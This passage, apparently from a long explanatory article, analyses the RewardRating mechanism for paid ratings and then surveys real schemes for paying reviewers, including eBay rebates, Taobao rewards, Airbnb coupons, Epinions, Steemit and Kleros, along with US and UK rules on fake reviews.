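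An attacker would also need the same number of fake ratings on any site that publishes a plain average, so the steepness doesn't come from the coins. RewardRating adds a price for each fake rating, and its protection depends on how much of that price the attacker loses.

In the paper's own scenario he loses almost none of it. The first five-star coin has no eligible holder, so its fee goes to the site's owner, if the site treats it like the fee on a restaurant's first coin. After that, the average is above 1 and only the attacker holds coins above it, so every later fee he pays comes back to him and the 100 honest raters he outweighs receive nothing. To raise an average of 1 held by 100 people to 3, he buys 100 coins for $200, collects $99 in fees and holds coins that he can sell back for $100. He loses one dollar, plus whatever he could have earned on the $100 while the site held it.

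If the site rounds each coin's share down to the cent, the attacker loses another $17 on his 100 coins, and beyond 101 coins he loses every fee in full. But honest raters on a busy page lose their fees in the same way.

An attack costs a little more at the restaurant in the earlier example, where some people already hold high ratings. The owner needs 22 five-star coins to raise the average from 2.00 to 4.00. He pays $22 in fees and gets $18.90 back, so he loses $3.10, ignoring rounding. From then on, he receives most of the fee whenever a satisfied customer buys a five-star coin. Four such customers in a row would pay him $3.75, which is more than he lost. He earns nothing from customers who rate below the average, as Vakilinia and colleagues point out, but a restaurant with some satisfied customers lets its owner earn back the cost of his fake ratings.

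Changing who receives the fees does not solve the problem. If fees went to holders on the opposite side of the average, the attacker would pay the honest one-star raters, but honest raters who then tried to bring the average down would pay him. The site cannot tell an attack from a correction, because both are purchases that move the average. If the site kept every fee, attackers would recover none of theirs, but honest raters would also have to pay to give their opinion.

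Selling creates another weakness. If the four one-star raters sell their coins after the owner's first purchase in the example, the average jumps from 2.25 to 2.88, although nobody has changed their mind. An honest rater may want her money back once the fees stop coming in. An attacker who wants the rating to last has a reason to leave his money in, so his coins may carry more weight as others sell.

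### Where the profit comes from

Even without attackers, most honest raters can lose money. For example, if 100 raters all buy the same coin and keep it, each fee after the first is split equally among the earlier buyers. The kth buyer therefore collects 1/k of the next fee, 1/(k + 1) of the one after that, and so on.

| Position among 100 raters | Fees collected | Gain or loss after her own fee |
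|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.18 | +4.18 |
| 10th | 2.35 | +1.35 |
| 37th | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50th | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 100th | 0 | −1.00 |

The first 37 raters break even or better and the other 63 lose, although all 100 agree about the restaurant. Each rater recovers her fee only once the number of coins has grown to about 2.7 times what it was when she bought hers. The tenth buyer therefore needs 17 more buyers, and the hundredth needs 171.

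Rewarding early raters makes some sense, as in the market Avery and colleagues designed, but there is always a last rater. If everyone knows there will be 100 raters, the hundredth is certain to lose her fee and has no financial reason to buy. The same reasoning then applies to the ninety-ninth and each earlier rater, as it does to a finite line of raters under peer prediction. Raters together lose at least the first fee, before counting the effort of reviewing, so the accounting bound on balanced payments applies here too.

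Miller and colleagues' sequential version of peer prediction also uses later raters' money, but it does not depend on growth. Each score is a transfer between one rater and one later rater, so the thousandth rater faces the same kind of bet as the tenth. RewardRating divides each new fee among all eligible holders, so a rater's prospects get worse with every coin others bought before her.

Vakilinia and colleagues recognized part of this problem in the preprint. As the number of holders grows, each holder earns less from each new fee, so strategic raters will prefer other investments and new honest raters will be reluctant to join. They proposed limiting how much a coin can earn and having the site automatically buy back any coin that reaches the limit. The total number of coins would stay fixed, and the site would calculate the average from coins bought within a recent period.

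Limiting each coin's payout does not provide the missing money. Suppose the fee is $1 and the limit is $1.10, so that each rater who reaches the limit makes 10 cents. After selling 1,000 coins, the site has collected $1,000 in fees, enough to pay off at most 909 raters, so at least 91 are still waiting. After 10,000 coins, at least 910 are waiting, and the number keeps growing. If the site instead keeps the number of coins fixed at 50, and all have the same rating, each coin stays for the next 50 purchases and collects a fiftieth of each fee, so its holder gets back only the dollar she paid.

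In the journal version, Vakilinia and colleagues add that without another source of money, the number of people holding coins will outgrow the number selling them. This could lead to a Ponzi scheme, where earlier investors' profits come only from later investors' money. They propose charging the rated business. Once the fixed number of coins is in circulation, the site buys back the oldest coin with the same rating each time someone buys a new one, and the business's money pays for the holder's profit.

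### Charging the business

With this repair, if each review takes effort worth 10 cents and the restaurant pays 10 cents for it, raters can break even however many there are. But the payment breaks one of the two requirements that Vakilinia and colleagues set at the start. In both the preprint and the journal version, they say that reviewers should supply all the money in the system, with no outside subsidy.

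The paper makes the business the payer because money from any other source would tempt the business's owner to post fake ratings and collect the profit. He cannot gain by paying his own money to himself, but he does not lose by it either. If the site charges him 10 cents per rating, each of his own fake coins costs him 10 cents and earns him 10 cents. If it charges a fixed sum in advance, he can use fake accounts to win some of it back. The paper does not specify which kind of charge it means.

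Rivals become a bigger problem, because a competitor who buys one-star coins would now collect a profit from the restaurant he is attacking. With several accounts, he could buy one coin after another, and each purchase would trigger the sale of one of his older coins. Restaurants might also refuse to pay, since a guide that lists every restaurant in town has no contract with most of them. Those that do pay may expect something in return, as sellers who fund rebates for reviews often do.

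Averaging only recent purchases also makes attacks cheaper. If a restaurant has 500 one-star ratings but only 100 are recent, an attacker needs 300 five-star coins instead of 1,500 to reach an average of 4, but he has to keep buying as his older coins drop out of the average.

Vakilinia and colleagues rely on strong authentication and a limit of one coin per person to handle much of this. If the limit works, one owner cannot buy 22 coins, and a rival cannot cycle money through several accounts. But fake accounts were the main problem the mechanism was supposed to address, and a site that can reliably enforce the limit has already prevented most of them without charging a fee. The limit would also remove the feature praised most in the online note, that raters can show how sure they are by buying more coins. It would not remove the incentive to guess what the next person will buy, or stop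 a group of friends from each buying one coin.

Vakilinia and colleagues also note that people who do not want to invest money cannot rate, so the average covers only those willing to pay, and that attackers can still move the score if they spend enough. In the journal version, they therefore suggest using RewardRating alongside an ordinary rating system to give customers a second opinion on a business. Comparing the two averages could be informative, though a gap between them might mean that the free site has fake ratings or that different people take part.

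The preprint's next step was to build the system with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and pay out money without a trusted operator, and to let people buy coins through a browser add-on. The journal version leaves this for future work. New blockchain accounts cost almost nothing to create, so such a system would still need an outside way to enforce one coin per person. Neither version includes an experiment with real raters. In March 2025, EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed no citations of Vakilinia and colleagues' article.

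## Who pays for reviews on real platforms

The final version of RewardRating needs money from the business that customers are rating. Sellers on large marketplaces have paid for reviews for years, and some marketplaces have paid too.

### When the seller pays

*Reputation, Trust, and Rebates* (Li 2006) proposes letting online sellers offer a rebate to any buyer who leaves feedback, good or bad. At the time, 99 percent of the feedback eBay buyers left was positive, but one study Li cites estimated that 86.5 percent of buyers were satisfied.

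The restaurant odds from earlier sections show how the rebate works. Suppose half of all sellers are good and complete 85 percent of their sales properly, and the other half are bad and complete 45 percent. An item is worth $10 to a buyer if the sale goes well and nothing otherwise. Buyers bid $6.50 when they know nothing about a seller, $8.50 when they know the seller is good and $4.50 when they know the seller is bad. If leaving feedback takes effort worth 50 cents and nobody rewards it, nobody leaves any, and every seller gets $6.50.

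Suppose a seller offers a $1 rebate. Buyers bid 50 cents more, because the rebate is worth 50 cents more than their effort. The seller receives $7, pays back $1 and keeps $6. He would keep the same amount with a larger rebate, so in effect he pays only for the buyer's effort.

Li shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers offer rebates, even though they gain the most from feedback. If buyers took a rebate as proof of a good seller, a bad seller could offer one too and keep $8.00 instead of $4.50. Both types therefore offer rebates, and buyers learn from the feedback which sellers are good. A good seller's earnings rise toward $8.00 per sale. A bad seller keeps $6.00 on his first sale and $4.86 after one bad report. After two bad reports, he would keep $4.28 with a rebate and $4.50 without one, so he stops offering it.

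The cost of leaving feedback must not exceed

(1 − μ)(α − β),

where μ is the share of good sellers, and α and β are the chances that good and bad sellers complete a sale properly. In the example this is 20 percent of the item's value, or two dollars. Li compares a 10-dollar book with a 1,300-dollar computer. Buyers might pay 50 cents more for the book from a good seller, which may not cover the cost of feedback, but they might pay 200 dollars more for the computer.

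A bad seller can also escape his record by opening a new account. Li proposes an entry charge, which comes to 35 cents in this example under her formula. But the formula averages over the good and bad reports that a seller might get on his first sale. A seller who already has a bad report can raise his next price by $1.14 if he starts again, so the charge would have to be larger to deter him.

Li assumes that buyers tell the truth, because they rarely meet the same seller twice and gain nothing by lying. The rebate, like a flat fee, makes honesty only weakly incentive compatible.

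Li and Xiao (2010), in *Money Talks?*, tested the rebate in a laboratory, where they could compare each report with what the seller had done. Their 214 participants played ten rounds as buyers or sellers, with a new random partner each time. If the buyer did not buy, both earned 35 points. If the buyer bought and the seller shipped, both earned 50. If the seller kept the money and shipped nothing, the seller earned 60 and the buyer earned 10. Buyers could see the seller's earlier feedback.

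| Feedback rule | Share of buyers who bought |
|---|---|
| The computer reports every sale truthfully | 79% |
| Buyers pay 5 points to report | 70% |
| Buyers pay 10 points to report | 68% |
| Buyers pay 10 points, and the seller offers to refund 5 | 84% |
| Buyers pay 10 points, and the seller declines to offer a refund | 36% |

The differences among the first three rules could be due to chance. The gap between the last two shows that buyers took a missing rebate as a warning. They had reason to, since sellers who offered the rebate in more than half of the rounds shipped 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for other sellers. Buyers who always got the offer completed about as many successful trades as those with automatic feedback. The published version, *Money Talks*, notes that the rebate helped even though it did not cover the full cost of reporting.

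Only three reports in the experiment did not match what the seller had done. But even with the refund, buyers paid 5 points to report, so nobody could profit from a careless review. The experiment therefore shows that people willing to pay to report usually tell the truth, but not that paid reviewers do.

In Li and Xiao's laboratory experiment, when reporting cost 10 points, buyers reported 40 percent of the sellers who cheated them and only 4 percent of those who shipped. The refund made reports on honest sellers more common and had no detectable effect on reports of cheating. On eBay, the missing reports are mostly negative, which Li and Xiao attribute partly to fear of retaliation. Sellers in the laboratory could not retaliate because they could not rate buyers.

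### A dollar for feedback on eBay

Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested feedback rebates on eBay. They sold identical USB drives from two accounts, for $3.82 on average, and offered buyers no rebate, one dollar or two dollars for leaving feedback. The listings asked buyers for their honest opinion. Cabral and Li shipped some drives promptly and others after two weeks.

Buyers who got prompt service left feedback 76 percent of the time without a rebate, 79 percent with one dollar and 93 percent with two, and all of it was positive. Late shipments produced more varied reports:

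| Rebate | Late shipments | Positive reports | Neutral reports | Negative reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| $1 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $2 | 15 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Every buyer in this table had the same drive and the same delay, so an unbiased payment would have left the mix of reports unchanged, but the share that were neutral or negative fell from 42 percent to 9 percent. This is a stronger check on honesty than most field studies have, though it rests on few reports. If the two-dollar rebate had no effect on what people wrote, a drop this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The abstract of the published *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* reports that rebates significantly reduced negative feedback after slow shipping, and interprets this as buyers returning a favor. It also concludes that larger rebates barely made feedback more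 likely.

In Li's model, buyers bid more when a seller offers a rebate, so the seller pays only for their effort in leaving a review. On eBay, bidders ignored the rebate, even though two dollars was about half the price of a drive, so the seller paid all of it himself.

After buyers complained to eBay about the late shipments, one of the two accounts fell below the site's minimum standards for sellers, so Cabral and Li finished the experiment with the other.

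### Taobao's reward for informative reviews

Buyers on eBay may have suspected that a seller would not pay for a bad review. Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, addressed that worry in March 2012 by handling the payment itself, an idea Li had suggested to Alibaba's researchers a few months earlier. A seller who wants to reward feedback on an item deposits the money with Taobao, which freezes it until the offer ends. Software checks each review's length and content, including whether it mentions the item's main features, and Taobao pays the reward for informative reviews, whether positive or negative.

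Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, studied almost seven million purchases from 12,857 sellers of phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans between September 2012 and February 2013. About 61 percent of the sellers offered a reward at least once. The average cash reward was 1.41 yuan, about 20 US cents.

An item sold about 30 percent more in months when its seller offered a reward, roughly the effect of a 9 percent price cut. The gain was much larger for phones and jeans than for memory cards, whose quality a buyer can mostly judge in advance. The number of ratings without comments rose 14 percent, although such ratings never earn the reward. Li and colleagues conclude that many of the extra buyers came because they took the reward as a sign of a good seller.

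Sellers with a higher share of positive ratings were more likely to offer rewards, so an offer was some evidence of a good seller. In Li's model, by contrast, good and bad sellers both offer rewards, and buyers learn nothing from the offer. Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), in *Buying reputation as a signal of quality*, add that sellers tend to choose rewards for high-quality products with no established feedback.

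The rewards also produced longer reviews. The share of purchases followed by a comment of at least 24 Chinese characters rose by about seven percentage points, from an average of 21 percent across the sample.

Nobody could check whether a particular pair of jeans deserved its rating, so Li and colleagues judged honesty by whether rewards changed the share of positive ratings. For the same item from the same seller, that share fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the rewards did not buy praise, but it is weak evidence because about 99 percent of ratings were already positive, which left almost no room for a reward to raise the share.

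The sales figures may also reflect other changes, because sellers chose when to offer rewards and might have improved their photographs or service in the same month. Comparing each item with itself rules out fixed differences between sellers but not such changes.

Some sellers also bypassed the system. They put cards in their parcels that promised money only for positive feedback, and outside websites sold good ratings. Taobao gives sellers the buyer's phone number, and some sellers repeatedly called unhappy buyers to ask them to change their ratings.

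### When the platform pays

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Who should pay for online reviews?*, argue that rewards from sellers can make readers doubt the reviews, so the platform should encourage honest opinions instead. In their model, readers judge a seller by both the number of reviews and how truthful they seem, and more of one can make up for less of the other. A platform therefore does not need a review from every customer. The paper also calculates the minimum and maximum rebate a platform should offer.

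*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyzes an experiment in which Airbnb offered to pay guests for reviews. It ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 homes that had bookings but no reviews. If a guest had not left a review within about eight or nine days of checking out, Airbnb sent a reminder. For half of the homes, chosen at random, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing one.

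| | Reminder only | Reminder and coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who left a review | 24.2% | 37.0% |
| Average rating, out of 5 | 4.48 | 4.41 |
| Homes that eventually got a review | 72.8% | 78.4% |

The coupon produced more reviews. For every 100 guests offered the coupon, 37 earned one, but only about 13 of them wrote a review because of it. Airbnb therefore issued coupons with a face value of about 72 dollars for each additional review. The real cost was lower, because guests could use a coupon only within a year and on a stay of at least 75 dollars.

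A home that gained a review because of the coupon had 9 percent more bookings over the next 120 days, but the stays were shorter, and Fradkin and Holtz find no detectable effect on nights sold or revenue. Guests also did not end up in homes that suited them better. Complaints were about as common as before, and guests who stayed in homes from the coupon group later spent slightly fewer nights on Airbnb.

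Fradkin and Holtz give two reasons. Most of these homes would soon have received a review anyway, and the coupon brought the typical first review forward by only six days. Airbnb also showed a star rating only after three reviews, as an average rounded to the nearest half star, so one extra rating rarely changed what later guests saw. They contrast this with an experiment on an online labor market, where hiring inexperienced workers and reviewing them greatly increased later demand for their work. Unlike hiring, a coupon for guests cannot help a home that nobody books.

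Reviews can be valuable on average while an additional one is worth less than it costs, which matters for a site that hopes to fund reviews from its own income. Avery and colleagues showed that a broker can charge later customers for the benefit of an early review, but Airbnb's coupon went to homes where the benefit was too small to detect.

The lower ratings suggest that guests did not give praise in return for the coupon. Fradkin and Holtz think it prompted reviews from guests with mediocre stays who would otherwise not have written one. Review text matched the star ratings equally well in both groups, which shows that paid reviewers were consistent, though nobody could check the stays themselves. Even with a coupon, guests who had complained to customer service were less likely than others to write a review.

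Paying for reviews does not always lower ratings. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* compares a review platform that suddenly began paying for reviews with Amazon over the same period. Reviews on the paying platform became significantly more positive. Airbnb limited its coupon to guests who had completed a stay and not reviewed it after a week, whereas an open offer may attract people who simply want the money and find praise easiest to write.

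Payment can also drive reviewers away. *Paying online community members to write product reviews backfires badly* (2017) describes research in *Marketing Science* which found that paying users of social platforms reduced the number of reviews, especially among users with many connections. Well-connected users may have the most to lose if their friends think they write for money. Airbnb's guests had no followers, which may be why a coupon increased reviews there.

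### Sharing income and issuing tokens

Epinions, a consumer review site that opened in 1999, first paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, and some members formed circles to read and praise one another's work. Under a later program called Income Share, the site divided part of its revenue among reviewers according to how much each review had helped readers decide whether to buy. Reviews that discouraged a purchase could also earn money.

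Income Share avoids the weakness of equal shares because a reviewer's pay depends on her own reviews. But a site can count only the purchases that follow a review, not those it prevented, so any reward for useful criticism rests on an estimate. Epinions kept its formula secret to make cheating harder. This also kept reviewers from seeing which kind of work paid best, which weakens the incentive to write careful reviews as well as the incentive to cheat. eBay acquired Epinions in 2005 as part of Shopping.com, and the site stopped accepting reviews in 2014.

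Steemit, a blogging site that opened in 2016, paid its contributors in tokens that its blockchain, Steem, regularly created. Most of the new tokens went into a pool for people who wrote posts or voted for them. Contributors could sell the tokens for ordinary currency.

Everyone who held tokens bore the cost. From the end of 2016 the supply was set to grow by about 9.5 percent a year, with the rate falling slowly after that. At 9.5 percent, a holder who earned no rewards would lose 8.7 percent of her share of all tokens in a year. In that sense participants funded the rewards themselves, and they could avoid this only by selling their tokens. The tokens had a dollar value only as long as other people wanted to buy them, so the scheme depended on new money from outside, much as RewardRating depends on new raters.

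Steem weighted each vote by the number of tokens the voter had locked up, so people gained nothing by opening more accounts, but they could gain by voting for themselves. After Steem made rewards proportional to voting power in 2017, someone with 1 percent of the active voting power could collect about 1 percent of the reward pool by voting only for their own posts, whatever the posts contained. Large holders also sold their votes through automated accounts known as bid bots. Authors had a reason to buy a vote whenever it cost less than the reward it brought, even if nobody read the post.

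In 2019 Steem's developers raised the voters' share of rewards from a quarter to a half, to make voting for other people's posts more attractive, and made it cheaper to vote against overpaid posts. In 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought Steemit. Many users objected to his control over the system and left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that they ran themselves.

### What the law allows

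In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews. It also forbids businesses to offer rewards on the condition, stated or implied, that a review express "a particular sentiment", positive or negative. A business that knowingly breaks the rule can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC had acted against such payments under older law. In 2019 the snack company UrthBox paid $100,000 to settle charges that included giving customers free boxes for positive reviews without disclosing the reward. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the new rule.

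The rule does not forbid paying for reviews, although separate FTC guidance says that reviewers should disclose a payment that readers would not expect. A rebate like Taobao's or a coupon like Airbnb's would comply with the ban on paying for a particular sentiment, because reviewers receive the same reward for good and bad reviews. A card in a parcel that promises money for five stars would violate it. The rule would also allow Cabral and Li's rebate, which rewarded any feedback and asked for an honest opinion, yet their buyers still gave kinder feedback. The rule regulates the terms of an offer, so it cannot prevent the gratitude that the offer may produce.

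The United Kingdom puts more weight on disclosure. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, bans submitting or commissioning a fake review, or one that hides that the reviewer was rewarded. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep such reviews off their pages. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. After the regulator investigated them under earlier law, Google and Amazon promised in 2025 to do more against fake reviews.

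Neither law was written with peer scoring in mind, and it is not obvious how the American rule applies to a payment that depends on agreement with other reviewers. On a plain reading, this is not payment for a particular sentiment, because no sentiment is required in advance and a negative review can earn as much as a positive one if other reviewers were also unhappy.

But the rule also covers implied conditions. Suppose a site where 99 percent of ratings are positive, as on Taobao, pays a reviewer a dollar if her rating matches another reviewer's. Before considering her own experience, she can expect 99 cents for a positive rating and one cent for a negative one. A regulator could reasonably say that the site pays for praise. Peer prediction is easier to defend because it adjusts payments for how common each rating is.

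A site would also have to explain the payments to its readers. In Britain, a review that could earn or lose its writer money would probably count as a rewarded review, even if all the money came from other reviewers.

### Whether any platform uses balanced peer scoring

No large review platform is known to pay its reviewers through a balanced peer-scoring scheme. Taobao's sellers, Airbnb and Epinions paid reviewers without scoring them on one another's reports, and Steemit let users vote on posts but did not check whether a post was true. Most evidence on how people respond to peer scoring comes from experiments such as the candy game on Mechanical Turk.

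The closest scheme in regular use is probably Kleros, a small blockchain-based online arbitration service. Its jurors deposit tokens and vote on a dispute without seeing the other votes. Jurors who vote with the minority lose part of their deposit to those who vote with the majority, so these transfers balance. The parties to the dispute also pay fees. Because Kleros rewards agreement, a juror who notices something the others are likely to miss has a reason to vote with them anyway.
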